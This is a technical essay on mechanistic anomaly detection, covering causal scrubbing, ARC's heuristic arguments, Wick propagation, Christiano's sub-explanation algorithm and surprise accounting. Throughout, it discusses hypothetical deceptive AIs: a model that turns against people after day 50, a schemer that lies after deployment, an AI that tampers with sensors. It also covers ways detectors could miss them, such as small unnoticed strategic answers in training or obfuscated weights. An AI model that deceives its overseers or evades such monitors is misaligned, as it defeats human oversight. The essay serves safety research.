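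Averaging can also hide the evidence against a false hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small artificial computations whose true workings were known in advance. One of them adds up a list of numbers and then wrongly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that this number doesn't matter. When causal scrubbing swaps it, the error falls to 0 in a quarter of cases, rises to 4 in another quarter, and stays at 2 in the rest. The average is still 2, so the false hypothesis scores 100 percent. Checking the cases one by one would have exposed it, and an anomaly detector has to judge single cases anyway.

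The same tests confirmed a limitation that Redwood had pointed out. A hypothesis can treat a large part of a network as a single box and describe only what the box computes, in which case it fits any mechanism that gives the right results on the test data. These mechanisms may behave very differently on other data, so an interpretation "is only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it."

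### What day 50 contradicts

Xu's date-checking AI, which plans to turn against people from day 50, is a malicious implementation of this kind. An explanation that treats the AI as a black box labeled "behaves well" fits all 40 days of training perfectly. A proper explanation has to describe what happens inside the AI to produce that behavior.

Suppose that we look inside and write down how the system works:

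(a) If the check finds a date before day 50, the system behaves well.

(b) If the check finds any other date, the system turns against people.

These statements are true, but they do not explain why the system behaved well on all 40 days. That depends on how the check came out, which they leave open. If we had to guess, and gave the two results equal odds, we would expect about 20 bad days out of 40, and there were none. To account for the record, we have to add a third statement:

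(c) The check always finds a date before day 50.

In the interview with Filan, Xu calls this a lemma, an intermediate step the argument needs to reach its conclusion. The good behavior on all 40 days now follows, and day 50 makes claim (c) false.

Requiring coverage when choosing an explanation rules out empty ones, because they do not account for the training record. The chosen explanation therefore makes a claim that a new input could later contradict. This is the best answer to the deletion argument, because a detector can then use the non-contradiction test on new inputs without accepting vacuous explanations.

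However, this depends on two choices. First, the explanation must account for the training record as a whole, without being given the result of each day's check. If those results are among the known facts about each day, (a) is enough to cover all 40 days one at a time, and (c) is unnecessary. Second, the detector must apply (c) to new inputs. If (c) is strictly a statement about the training period, it remains true on day 50 and after. Xu reads it as a continuing expectation, so the check "should have" come out the same way again.

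Requiring coverage doesn't expose every hidden mechanism either. The good behavior in Xu's example depends on the date check, so any explanation of that behavior has to mention the check. But the secret sticker that makes the cat network label a truck "cat" is an additional route to the label, so an explanation of why whiskered pictures get that label doesn't have to mention stickers. We need the claim that the sticker feature is always low only if we also have to explain why the network doesn't label ordinary trucks "cat". If we require coverage of "cat" labels alone, the explanation can omit this claim, which the non-contradiction test needs.

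Vikrant Varma raised a related objection in a comment on the Alignment Research Center post. A model's deceptive reasoning may be one of the causes of its outputs in training, in which case it belongs to the usual explanation. Christiano replied with the example of a model that considers, on every input, whether to tell the truth or betray its users, and always decides in training to tell the truth. To match the training outputs, a good explanation has to capture that constant choice. But an explanation that replaces the deliberation with the fixed answer "tell the truth" accounts for those outputs equally well, and it does not account for an output where the model has decided to lie.

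Christiano describes this as a failure of coverage, whereas Xu describes day 50 as a case where a claim fails. The constant answer has the same role as statement (c), and on the new input it is false as well as unhelpful. The choice between the tests matters less when an explanation contains such a claim.

### Explanations that account for everything

Statements (a) and (b) by themselves create the opposite problem. Together they are the whole program, so given the result of the check, they entail what the system will do on any day, including day 50. The attack follows from (b) and contradicts neither statement, so if the explanation consists of only these two statements, neither test flags the attack.

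A full trace of a network's computation can fail in the same way. Xu accepts that exhaustively computing everything gives an argument for any behavior of a network, and he concludes that the length of an argument has to matter. ARC conjectures that every phenomenon has an explanation roughly as long as the phenomenon itself.

A full trace might mean either of two things. The first is a record of every calculation on every reference input. This record is extremely long and, like a lookup table, contains nothing about new inputs, so the coverage test would flag all of them. The second is a general instruction to run the network on any input. It covers every output and is only as long as the network. A length limit easily excludes the record, but it must be well below the size of the network to exclude the instruction.

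A catch-all can also be very short. Causal scrubbing lets researchers replace a computation with any other that gives the same results on the dataset, and then explain the replacement. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* points out that if a model performs perfectly and the function under study is its loss, this rule lets them replace the function with the constant zero. The explanation is then "the loss is zero because it is always zero". *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer account of the method by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, calls this freedom to rewrite one of the method's biggest theoretical problems. It would defeat anomaly detection, because a mechanistic anomaly, by ARC's definition, also has a low loss, so an explanation that predicts a low loss everywhere would account for every anomaly.

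Filan suggested a more natural catch-all explanation to Xu. Suppose robbers are coming for the diamond, and the AI tampers with two sensors so that both keep reporting that it is there. Both report a diamond because the AI wanted them to. The same explanation would apply if the AI had built a wall and saved the real diamond. "The AI wanted X, therefore X" accounts for anything a capable AI brings about, whether legitimately or not.

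Xu replied that mechanisms have to be more detailed than that. Wanting a diamond to appear does not imply that a particular action will make one appear. The explanation has to describe how the action works, which here means how it manipulates each of the two sensors. A real diamond affects the sensors through different steps, so the explanation of the tampering would not match the usual one.

Christiano makes a similar demand in a reply to Ramana Kumar under the Alignment Research Center post. Kumar had contrasted an explanation in terms of the network's circuits with one consisting only of the claims that there was a diamond, the cameras worked, and the predictor predicts well. Christiano answered that a heuristic argument has to cover which activations are correlated, how, and why this leads to the predictions, and that it isn't enough to assert that the predictor works.

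An example in the causal scrubbing appendix shows what can happen when people are allowed to assert success as part of an explanation. A model has to guess the last bit of a scrambled version of a number, and it cannot compute that bit. In easy mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. "I don't know" scores zero in both. The model guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode, so it averages 0.25 points if the modes are equally common.

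Suppose someone proposes the false hypothesis that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode. To scrub a hard input, the algorithm looks for other inputs on which the model would give the same answer if the hypothesis were true. Half the time it finds an easy input on which the model guesses the bit that is correct for the hard one. The scrubbed model then earns 10 points for knowledge that came from the hypothesis. Its average in hard mode rises from 0 to 5, and its overall average rises to about 2.6, roughly ten times what the real model earns. A researcher who took better performance as a sign of a better explanation would be misled.

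So Xu is right to exclude bare assertions that the AI gets what it wants, but requiring more detail is probably not enough. A network might have a general planning procedure that searches through possible actions and returns one that it predicts will lead the sensors to show a diamond. "The search returned an action with a predicted diamond" is a fairly detailed claim about the network's internals, but it is equally true of the wall and of the tampering. To separate them, the explanation has to include the later step in which the network works out why that action leads to that reading. A rule that explanations must be detailed doesn't specify how much detail is needed, and a person who has seen only the reference set may not know at which step a future anomaly will differ from the usual mechanism.

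Filan pressed a version of this point, arguing that if an AI is very good at achieving its goals, one can infer from its attempt that it will very probably succeed, whatever the details. Xu agreed that in a compelling sense this should count as a valid argument, and called the area confusing. One of the two ways forward he offered is to compare the trained AI with the same network before training, when its weights are random. The untrained network is far too incoherent to hack sensors, so if the sensors show a diamond, there is one. We could then ask whether the trained AI's diamonds appear for the same reason. This might help show that the reference set is free of tampering, but it relies on the notion of "the same reason" that the detector was supposed to provide.

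The other approach is to consider only systems that predict and do not choose actions. An honest predictor has no goal for what the sensors show, so the catch-all explanation is not available, and the detector can test directly whether the prediction comes from a diamond or from tampering. Xu regards this as the simplest setting, but says that assuming such a benign predictor is unrealistic in a variety of cases.

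ARC relies on more than detail. In his reply to Kumar, Christiano accepts that some explanations will account for both the training data and the anomaly, but he considers this harmless as long as another explanation accounts for only the training data. The detector would look for that narrower explanation by dropping parts of the full one.

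## How do heuristic arguments decide whether one output is accounted for?

A detector that drops parts of an explanation needs a rule for what the remaining parts imply about a particular input. ARC has published two procedures for this. The one in the 2022 post searches over many partial explanations, and the one in a 2024 research update compares a single estimate with the truth.

### From an average loss to a single loss

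The Alignment Research Center update starts with a network M whose average loss L on a reference distribution D is low. Researchers first look for a set of arguments Π that makes

G(average of L(x, M(x)) over D | Π)

low as well. Such a set explains why the network does well on D. Then comes a new input x*, on which the loss is again low, and the detector computes

G(L(x*, M(x*)) | Π).

If the loss on x* guessed from Π alone is low, the reasons for the network's good performance on D also account for its good performance on x*. If the guess is much higher than the true loss, which the detector can measure by running the network, the detector flags x* as a mechanistic anomaly.

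Suppose the cat network's loss is the surprise of the correct label in bits. Its average loss on the cats in the reference set is 0.1 bits, and Π describes the route through the whisker feature. For a new cat with visible whiskers, G should return an estimate close to 0.1, and the picture passes. A cat seen from behind, which the network recognizes by its tail, may have an equally low loss, but Π contains nothing about tails, so G returns its default estimate.

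ARC specifies this default in a footnote. Without arguments, G has no information about the structure of M, so it should estimate the loss as if M still had the random weights it started training with. Such a network does no better than chance, so with 100 labels its loss is about 6.6 bits. The estimate for the cat seen from behind is therefore far above the true loss, and the detector flags the picture.

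This procedure is a coverage test because G's default is pessimistic. If G's default were instead that networks do well without an argument to the contrary, the cat seen from behind would get a low loss estimate, and the detector would flag an input only if Π gave a positive reason to expect a failure there. The same formula would then be a non-contradiction test. Under the pessimistic default, an empty Π fails at the first step, because the estimated average loss on D is then also 6.6 bits.

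A full trace of the computation on x* would also defeat this procedure. ARC wants G to respect proofs, meaning that if an argument proves that a quantity lies between two bounds, G's estimate lies between them too. If Π contained a calculation of the loss on x*, the estimate would be exact and x* would always pass. So Π must contain only what explains the behavior on D, and G must not add any calculations.

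In a related problem, which ARC calls safe distillation, G does receive a full record of a computation. A fast network f behaves like a slow, trusted network s on D, and Π explains why. The estimator then computes

G(s(x*) | Π, record of f's computation on x*),

a prediction of what the trusted network would have done. The record can't make this trivial, because it determines f's output and not s's. ARC expects the two networks to differ on x* if x* is a mechanistic anomaly for f but not for s. A trusted network makes the task easier by giving a disagreement to look for. The original problem has no such standard, only a reference set and the idea of a "different reason".

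ARC also wants G to be linear, so that its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates for the terms. G's estimate of the average loss over a finite reference set then equals the average of its estimates for the individual inputs. If that average is 0.1 bits and none of the individual estimates is negative, a detector with a threshold of 3 bits can flag at most one reference input in 30. Linearity gives no such guarantee for an x* outside the reference set.

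Finding Π is a separate problem, which ARC considers one of the most important. ARC suggests that if the possible arguments have adjustable parameters, the method that trains the network might train the explanation at the same time.

### Splitting a product on one input

G is hypothetical, but ARC has simple estimators that work through a calculation step by step and keep track of averages. Addition is easy because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For multiplication, the rule is

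E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

where the covariance Cov(X, Y) measures how far X and Y rise and fall together. The estimator presumes independence, which means setting the covariance to zero, until an argument points out that it isn't.

In an example that Xu gave Filan, a camera and a scale both detect a diamond that is there half the time, so each sensor is on half the time. If the sensors were independent, both would be on 25 percent of the time, but because the diamond sets off both, they are both on 50 percent of the time. If X and Y are 1 when their sensors are on and 0 when they are off, then XY is 1 only when both are on. Its mean is 0.5, which is the 0.25 expected under independence plus a covariance of 0.25.

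A detector has to judge one input, and Xu conceded that it makes little sense to ask whether two sensors are correlated on a single data point. The estimator needs a version of the rule that applies to the product itself. Write X = μ_X + a and Y = μ_Y + b, where μ_X and μ_Y are the averages on the reference set and a and b are this input's deviations from them. Multiplying out gives

XY = μ_X μ_Y + μ_X b + μ_Y a + ab.

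Each average multiplies the *other* variable's deviation. Over the reference set, a and b average zero, and ab averages the covariance, σ. Adding and subtracting σ gives

XY = (μ_X μ_Y + σ) + μ_X b + μ_Y a + (ab − σ).

The first bracket is the average product. The remaining terms average zero, and their sum is the difference between this input's product and the average.

MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, treat products of any number of variables. A cumulant decomposition splits the expected value of a product into terms, one for each way of dividing the variables into groups. A Wick decomposition splits the product itself. For three variables, the expected value has five terms:

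E[XYZ] = μ_X μ_Y μ_Z + μ_X Cov(Y, Z) + μ_Y Cov(X, Z) + μ_Z Cov(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

The last term, κ, is the part of the three-way interaction that no pair of variables accounts for. Ten variables can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, so a practical estimator can include only the terms someone has pointed out.

"Wick propagation" is a tentative scheme for carrying such single-input estimates through a network. If an argument includes the interaction between X and Y, the estimator keeps every term and computes the product exactly. Otherwise it drops the interaction term, leaving μ_X μ_Y + μ_X b + μ_Y a. When Xu's sensors are both on, the averages and deviations are all 0.5, so the estimate is 0.75 instead of 1. When both are off, it is −0.25 instead of 0. The two cases are equally common, so the estimates average 0.25, which matches the estimate for the whole set under independence,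 as linearity requires.

ARC does not expect estimates to be reasonable by default, so an estimate might be −0.25 for something that is always 0 or 1. But it wants some argument to be able to correct an unreasonable estimate.

Christiano commented on the Alignment Research Center post that cumulants and Wick products had helped him see more clearly how to attribute an effect to one part of a heuristic argument. But Wick propagation is still only a sketch for calculations made of additions and multiplications. Causal scrubbing doesn't need this attribution step, because researchers can make the permitted swaps on one new input as easily as on a whole dataset.

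Combining several arguments is hard even when the quantity being estimated is an average. Christiano and colleagues studied the expected product of many jointly normal variables with means of zero. This expectation is a sum with one term for each way of pairing up the variables, so an argument might supply the total of some of the terms. The best weights for combining two such partial totals depend on how many terms the totals share. Christiano and colleagues proved that calculating these weights exactly is as hard as 3SAT, a standard problem with no known efficient algorithm. A detector faces the same problem whenever two arguments in Π describe overlapping mechanisms.

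### A coincidence that matters on one input

A term that hardly affects the average can be decisive on a single input. Xu's example is a coincidence of sensor noise. Now and then, a sensor reports a diamond that isn't there. Suppose that the camera and the scale each do this on 1 percent of inputs, and that one false report makes the other neither more nor less likely. Let S be 1 when the diamond is present, and let N₁ and N₂ be 1 when the camera and the scale give a false report. Both sensors are on exactly when

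S + N₁N₂ = 1.

The two false reports coincide on one input in 10,000.

Now drop the interaction between N₁ and N₂, as an estimator would if no argument mentioned it. The estimated average does not change, because their covariance is zero. The single-input estimates are also very good overall, and account for about 99.96 percent of the variance in whether both sensors are on. But consider an input with no diamond and two false reports. The estimate is

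0.01 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.02,

while the true value is 1. Nearly the whole effect is missing.

Xu told Filan that assuming the noises never coincide loses about 0.1 percent of the explanation of the model's behavior on average, but all of it on the input where they do coincide. Xu considers any such mismatch suspicious.

The estimator gives 0.02 rather than concluding that both sensors are on, even though it works from the actual readings of both. When Filan questioned this, Xu agreed that it sounds absurd, but said the estimator must be free to leave out even an obvious deduction if the reference set can be explained without it. But the explanation can't leave out the link from the diamond to both sensors at once, because it would then fail on about half the reference set. So if an action manipulates both sensors, the result relies on a deduction that the explanation was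 free to omit.

### The least generous explanation

The 2024 procedure uses one set of arguments, and its result depends on what that set contains. A thorough explanation of the vault model might well include camera tampering. As the Alignment Research Center post notes, tampering can have a small probability on the training distribution even if no training example contains any. An explanation that includes tampering will account for a faked image.

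Christiano's 2022 algorithm is designed for this situation. In the simplest version, the diamond can appear safe for N reasons, with probabilities p₁, …, p_N, and exactly one reason applies at a time. Nobody knows which reasons are bad, but the people who prepared the training set believe that the bad ones have a total probability of at most ε. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect. For a new input, the algorithm calculates the share of the effect that each plausibly good set explains and takes the smallest.

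Suppose the diamond always appears safe on the reference distribution, for one of three reasons: the night is quiet (probability 0.6), a locked door stops a thief (0.3995), or the image is faked (0.0005). If ε is 0.001, a plausibly good set must account for at least 0.999 of the total probability.

| Reasons kept | Share of reference behavior | Plausibly good? | Share explained when the image is fake |
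|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night, locked door, faked image | 1 | yes | 1 |
| Quiet night, locked door | 0.9995 | yes | 0 |
| Quiet night, faked image | 0.6005 | no | 1 |
| Locked door, faked image | 0.4 | no | 1 |

No single reason is enough, so only the first two rows count. When the image is fake, the set without faked images explains none of the effect, so the minimum is 0 and the detector flags the input. On a quiet night, both sets explain the whole effect, so the minimum is 1 and the input passes. If the locked door produced 80 percent of an effect and a faked image produced the other 20 percent, the minimum would be 0.8.

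This works even if faking hasn't been labeled as bad. If the bad reasons have a total share of at most ε, the good reasons together account for at least 1 − ε, so they form one of the plausibly good sets. The minimum can't be larger than the share that this set explains. A minimum of 0.95 therefore guarantees that good reasons account for at least 95 percent of the effect, without identifying which reasons are good.

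The guarantee depends on ε. If ε were 0.0001, the set without faked images would fall short of the required 0.9999, only the full explanation would qualify, and the detector would not flag the faked image. If ε were 0.41, the quiet night alone would be plausibly good, and the detector would flag every night when a locked door stopped a thief.

Christiano is optimistic about applying the same idea to heuristic explanations in general. Researchers find an explanation π of why the model often predicts a safe-looking diamond and choose an ε larger than the probability of tampering. A sub-explanation keeps some of the mechanisms in π and ignores the others. For each new input, the detector searches the plausibly good sub-explanations for the one that explains the least of the output.

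This coverage test is stricter than the one ARC described in 2024. The full explanation always counts as plausibly good, so an output it fails to account for gets a low minimum and is flagged. The detector also flags an output that the full explanation accounts for if some slightly smaller explanation does not.

Charlie Steiner asked in the Alignment Research Center comments whether this requires a second AI to inspect the first, and a third to inspect the second. Christiano replied that there is no second AI. Finding the explanation and finding a sub-explanation that leaves out the new output are both problems in NP, so a program can efficiently check a proposed solution even if it was hard to find. The owner therefore would not have to trust whatever did the searching. In the same reply, Christiano writes that the behavior is potentially anomalous if the search *fails* to find such a sub-explanation,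 but this is probably a slip, since the post and his other replies all state the opposite.

### Terms of a sum and hand-picked cases

Whether an output is accounted for depends on what counts as a sub-explanation. According to the Alignment Research Center post, choosing a sub-explanation must resemble picking terms from a sum rather than training a discriminator, a classifier that can label each case good or bad without constraint.

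Suppose the reference set contains a million inputs and ε is 0.001. If a sub-explanation could cover any arbitrary set of cases, there would be one that left out a new input and the thousand reference inputs most like it, yet still accounted for 99.9 percent of the reference behavior. The minimum would then be zero for every input, and the detector would flag everything. Because the algorithm takes a minimum, the harm must come from reasons that leave a given instance out, although the post describes the danger as always being able to find a plausibly good reason that *explains* the instance.

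Dropping a term from a sum removes a fixed amount from the total. The locked door accounts for 39.95 percent of the reference behavior, so an explanation that leaves it out for the sake of one input also fails to account for all the other nights when the door was the reason. When each output has a single reason, the algorithm flags the outputs whose reasons have a share of ε or less. With N reasons, those outputs can make up at most Nε of the reference distribution, or 0.3 percent in the example.

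The bound gets worse as the explanation becomes finer. Suppose someone describes the locked door as 400 separate mechanisms, one for each way a thief might try the handle, with equal shares of just under 0.001. Each is small enough to drop, so the detector now flags all the nights it used to pass because of the door, even though the model hasn't changed. If we keep splitting until every input has its own reason, we end up with the discriminator. The algorithm therefore needs a principled way to decide where one mechanism ends and another begins, and Christiano lists limiting the number of sub-explanations among the problems that could make the approach fail.

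### Can a program always tell two mechanisms apart?

Even a good list of mechanisms is of little use if no efficient program can tell which one produced a particular output. Christiano raised this problem in the Alignment Research Center comments. He wrote that in every case he knew of where a computation could return 1 through two clearly distinct mechanisms, an efficient (possibly randomized) algorithm could tell them apart, and he asked for counterexamples.

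One of Christiano's cases is a test for prime numbers. If n is prime, then xⁿ leaves the same remainder as x when divided by n, for every whole number x. A program can check this for a few values of x and report that n is probably prime. But 561 also passes for every x, although it is 3 × 11 × 17. It is the smallest of the Carmichael numbers, which are not prime but pass by coincidence. A small change to the test is enough to tell them from primes. If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. When divided by 561, 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67 and 67² leaves 1, so 561 is not prime. Christiano wondered whether this is a lucky fact about numbers or whether any such test could be strengthened in the same way.

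Another example is the determinant, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (p, q) and (r, s), it is ps − qr. With rows (2, 0) and (1, 0), the determinant is zero because each product contains a zero. With rows (2, 4) and (1, 2), it is zero because the two products happen to be equal. A program can distinguish these cases by keeping the zeros in place and replacing the other entries with random numbers. The first determinant will still be zero, but the second almost certainly won't be. The same method works in Christiano's version, where the tables are large and mostly zeros.

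Mechanisms are harder to tell apart when a program has been obfuscated. For example, a program that returns 1 if A or B is true can be scrambled so that its code no longer reveals A and B. Someone with the key can still tell the mechanisms apart efficiently by unscrambling the program, but finding an efficient method from the scrambled code may be infeasible. Christiano does not count this as a counterexample, because the distinguishing algorithm exists and takes no more space to write down than the program, though a detector would still have to find it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) accepts in its 2026 overview that if an adversary could scramble a model's weights in this way, analyzing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the training process and record each structure as it forms.

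### A decision that never varied

The Alignment Research Center post describes a model that predicts videos accurately in training only because it concludes it must do so to survive, and that lies after deployment to help a robot rebellion. Christiano replied to Vikrant Varma that an explanation can hold the model's decision to tell the truth fixed. We can restate this reply in terms of sub-explanations.

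Let d be 1 if the model decides to be honest and 0 if it decides to be strategic, let h be its honest answer, and let s be the answer that serves its plan. The output is

d × h + (1 − d) × s.

On the reference set, d is always 1, and the outputs vary only because the model's honest beliefs vary. A sub-explanation can therefore replace d with its training average, which is also 1. This leaves only h, which accounts for all the reference behavior. If the model expects the diamond to disappear but reports that it will stay, then h is 0, s is 1 and d is 0. The output is 1, but the sub-explanation predicts 0. The detector therefore flags the input, even though the full explanation, which includes the strategic reasoning, accounts for the lie.

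This reply assumes that the decision hardly varied in training. Suppose the model had already given strategic answers on 2 percent of the reference set, in small, unnoticed ways, and ε is 0.001. Holding d constant would then lose about 2 percent of the behavior, far more than the algorithm allows. Every plausibly good sub-explanation would have to include strategic answers, so a later betrayal by the same route would not be flagged. If the share had been 0.05 percent, the detector could still hold d constant.

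The reply also assumes that the model contains something like d. A schemer might instead run one general search for whatever best serves its long-term aims. That search would return honesty in training and betrayal on x*, so in a sense the schemer would act for the same reason both times. The detector could still catch it if some sub-explanation held the search's conclusion fixed while letting the honest answers vary. Whether such a sub-explanation exists depends on how the model's computation divides into mechanisms, which ARC has not yet defined. Defining mechanisms finely enough to catch every schemer might also bring back the problem of the 400 ways to try a handle.

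Ramana Kumar raised a different worry, which involves no deception. The model might contain something that functions like object permanence in training without really representing it. On a new input, this alien concept could still explain the steady image even though the diamond has gone. Christiano replied in the Alignment Research Center comments that he could not construct such a case and suspected that none exists. Anyone who proposes one has to specify what makes the diamond look undisturbed, and which circuit and which explanation cover both that event and an ordinary night. Christiano is less concerned about cases where the model mispredicts and the diamond visibly disappears, because further training can correct the error.

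Kumar then argued that the approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation of its prediction still applies, which is impossible if knowing just means that the usual explanation no longer applies. Christiano disagreed, though he does rely on what he calls a fuzzier philosophical claim: if every small argument that explains the training behavior also applies to the new input, then the model doesn't know that anything strange is happening. People can look for cases in which a model intuitively does know the difference and no argument separates the mechanisms. They can also look for a trained model that tampers with its sensors undetected, a test that doesn't depend on what "knowing" means. And if ARC ever finishes the algorithm, anyone can try it on real examples.

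Kumar's charge has some force as long as the algorithm is unfinished. Without a definition of heuristic argument, a defender can answer any proposed counterexample by saying that the right sub-explanation would have separated the mechanisms. Christiano admitted that it is hard to evaluate the third step of a plan before knowing how the first went.

### ARC's position in 2026

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a shift toward beating random sampling as a way to understand a network's outputs, a goal ARC can state more precisely than its earlier question. The shift is based on a belief called the matching sampling principle. In the 2026 Alignment Research Center overview's version, for any network architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture.

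"Mechanistic" has no settled definition, but ARC usually explains it to mean that the estimator must never assume that unseen behavior resembles the behavior it has seen. The overview illustrates this with the numbers up to 2³⁰. Score each number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to −20. Sampling divides by 1,000 and estimates −0.02. A mechanistic estimator presumes that each unchecked score is zero on average and unrelated to the others, so it divides by 2³⁰ and estimates about −0.00000002. It uses the checked scores only as information about the numbers that were checked, just as G uses the known digits in the sum of square roots only as information about those digits.

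ARC's new work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, reports an algorithm that outperforms sampling on wide multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, with random weights. The algorithm passes an approximate probability distribution through the network without running it on any particular input. This gives ARC a way to compute G's default estimate, the one G uses when nobody has offered any arguments about a network, at least for one simple architecture. If a trained network lies many standard deviations from that estimate, ARC believes that some structure must be responsible and that someone could point it out to G. But according to the overview, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

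An estimate of an average doesn't show whether one output is accounted for, and the main plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer requires knowing that. ARC plans to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe over a whole distribution of inputs, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The ARC overview describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient that is still a low priority and lacks a well-defined conjecture. The author thinks that, if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but he writes that he cannot begin to explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

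## What does surprise accounting charge an explanation for staying silent?

Both of ARC's procedures need someone to choose an explanation first, and that person might choose a vacuous one or a catch-all. ARC's proposed remedy, surprise accounting, puts a price in bits on both faults and prefers the explanation with the lowest total. It appeared in June 2024 in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The formula is

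total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation.

The first term counts the things that had to "work out" for the explanation to hold, with no reason to expect that they would. This is roughly the number of free parameters in the explanation. The second term measures how unlikely the behavior would still seem to someone who knew only the explanation. *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025) compares a surprise of s bits to tossing a fair coin s times and getting s heads.

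ARC compares the two terms to the length of a proof and the tightness of the bound it proves. Checking every input proves a small network's exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. A proof that the network is at least 0 percent accurate is short but useless. The proofs that give insight lie between these two. Length and tightness have no common unit, but both kinds of surprise are measured in bits, so we can add them.

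### A circuit that always returns TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit with eight TRUE-or-FALSE inputs. An AND gate returns TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate returns TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The top and bottom halves of the circuit each feed all eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, and a final gate combines the two results. Some of the wires also have NOT gates. The circuit returns TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 combinations of inputs, even though the arrangement of gates looks random.

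Someone with no explanation would consider TRUE and FALSE equally likely for each combination. The empty explanation adds 0 bits, but the behavior has a surprise of 1 bit for each of the 256 combinations, so the total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.

A first explanation is that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND, which takes 1 bit to specify. An OR gate with random inputs returns TRUE three quarters of the time, so the surprise of the behavior falls to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.

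The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate, so the two always disagree, a correlation of −1. In later layers, both wires have a NOT gate or neither does. The disagreement survives a layer if the two counterpart gates are of different types and disappears otherwise. Nobody has yet noticed whether they are, so the estimated correlation halves with each layer and reaches −0.125 at the final gate. An OR gate returns FALSE only when both its inputs are FALSE, which happens less often if they tend to disagree, so the probability of TRUE rises to 0.78125. The 15 pairs of wires add 1 bit each, and the OR gate adds another.

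The last pattern is that each AND gate in the top half is paired with an OR gate in the bottom half, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits for the seven pairs of gates. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always computes the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always returns TRUE.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise of the behavior | Total | Left on each input |
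|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 | 1 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 | 0.415 |
| OR gate and pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 | 0.356 |
| Complete pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 | 0 |

Leaving something out adds nothing to the first term but increases the second. The empty explanation, which passes the non-contradiction test on every input, has the highest total in the table. A false claim can add even more bits than an omission. If someone mistook the final gate for an AND, they would expect TRUE only a quarter of the time, and the behavior alone would contribute 2 bits of surprise per input, or 512 bits across all inputs.

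Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and removes barely more than 15 bits of surprise. It is worth describing because the next step would be useless without it. Describing the AND and OR pattern first would add 7 bits without reducing the surprise, bringing the total to about 114 bits. A search that added one claim at a time and kept only those that lowered the total could therefore miss a good explanation.

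ARC also proposes a way to tell when to stop looking for a better explanation. An explanation's total surprise should match the amount of optimization that produced the behavior, which here means the amount of selection used to get a circuit that always returns TRUE. The circuit's designer picked the top half at random, made the bottom half its negation and joined the two with an OR gate. A random circuit of the same shape would show the complete pattern about once in 2²³ tries, so there is no reason to expect an explanation with a total surprise much below 23 bits.

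### When is a lookup table good enough?

A lookup table for the circuit would list all 256 outputs. It would leave no surprise in the behavior, but the list takes 256 bits to specify, so the total surprise is the same as with no explanation.

Running the circuit on every input still adds surprise. ARC's *AlgZoo*, from January 2026, counts surprise whenever an estimate relies on a calculation or check with a surprising result. Each of the 256 runs would be such a check and would add 1 bit. The catch-all instruction to run the network and see what happens therefore adds as much surprise as the table.

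ARC accepts a lookup table as an explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. Suppose a network has memorized the birthdays of 1,000 unrelated people. Each birthday takes about 8.5 bits to specify, so a table takes about 8,500 bits. The dates have no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so the table is good enough. If the network instead adds two-digit numbers, a table of 10,000 sums would take tens of thousands of bits. A description of how the network adds columns and carries digits would probably need far fewer, so the table would be a poor explanation.

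The birthday example also shows that the formula alone doesn't determine which explanation a detector should use. The table takes 8,500 bits to describe and leaves no surprise, while the empty explanation takes no bits and leaves 8,500 bits of surprise. The totals are equal, but the coverage test passes the memorized birthdays if the explanation includes the table and flags them if it doesn't.

### From the whole distribution to one input

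A detector needs only the second term when it examines a new input, because the first is fixed and counted once for the whole reference set. If the explanation were chosen for a single input to the circuit, the complete pattern would take 23 bits to describe and save only 1. The explanation therefore has to be fixed on the reference set before the new input arrives.

The last column of the table gives the surprise that remains on one input. With the OR gate alone, each TRUE output still has a surprise of 0.415 bits, so no threshold can separate one TRUE output from another. A FALSE output, perhaps from a faulty gate, would have a surprise of only 2 bits. With the complete pattern, TRUE has no surprise and FALSE is impossible.

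The penalty for leaving something unexplained depends on using ordinary surprise. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes an alternative, residual information surprise, which subtracts the smallest surprise any outcome could have had from the surprise of the actual outcome. If a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, every landing point is improbable but equally surprising, so the residual is zero.

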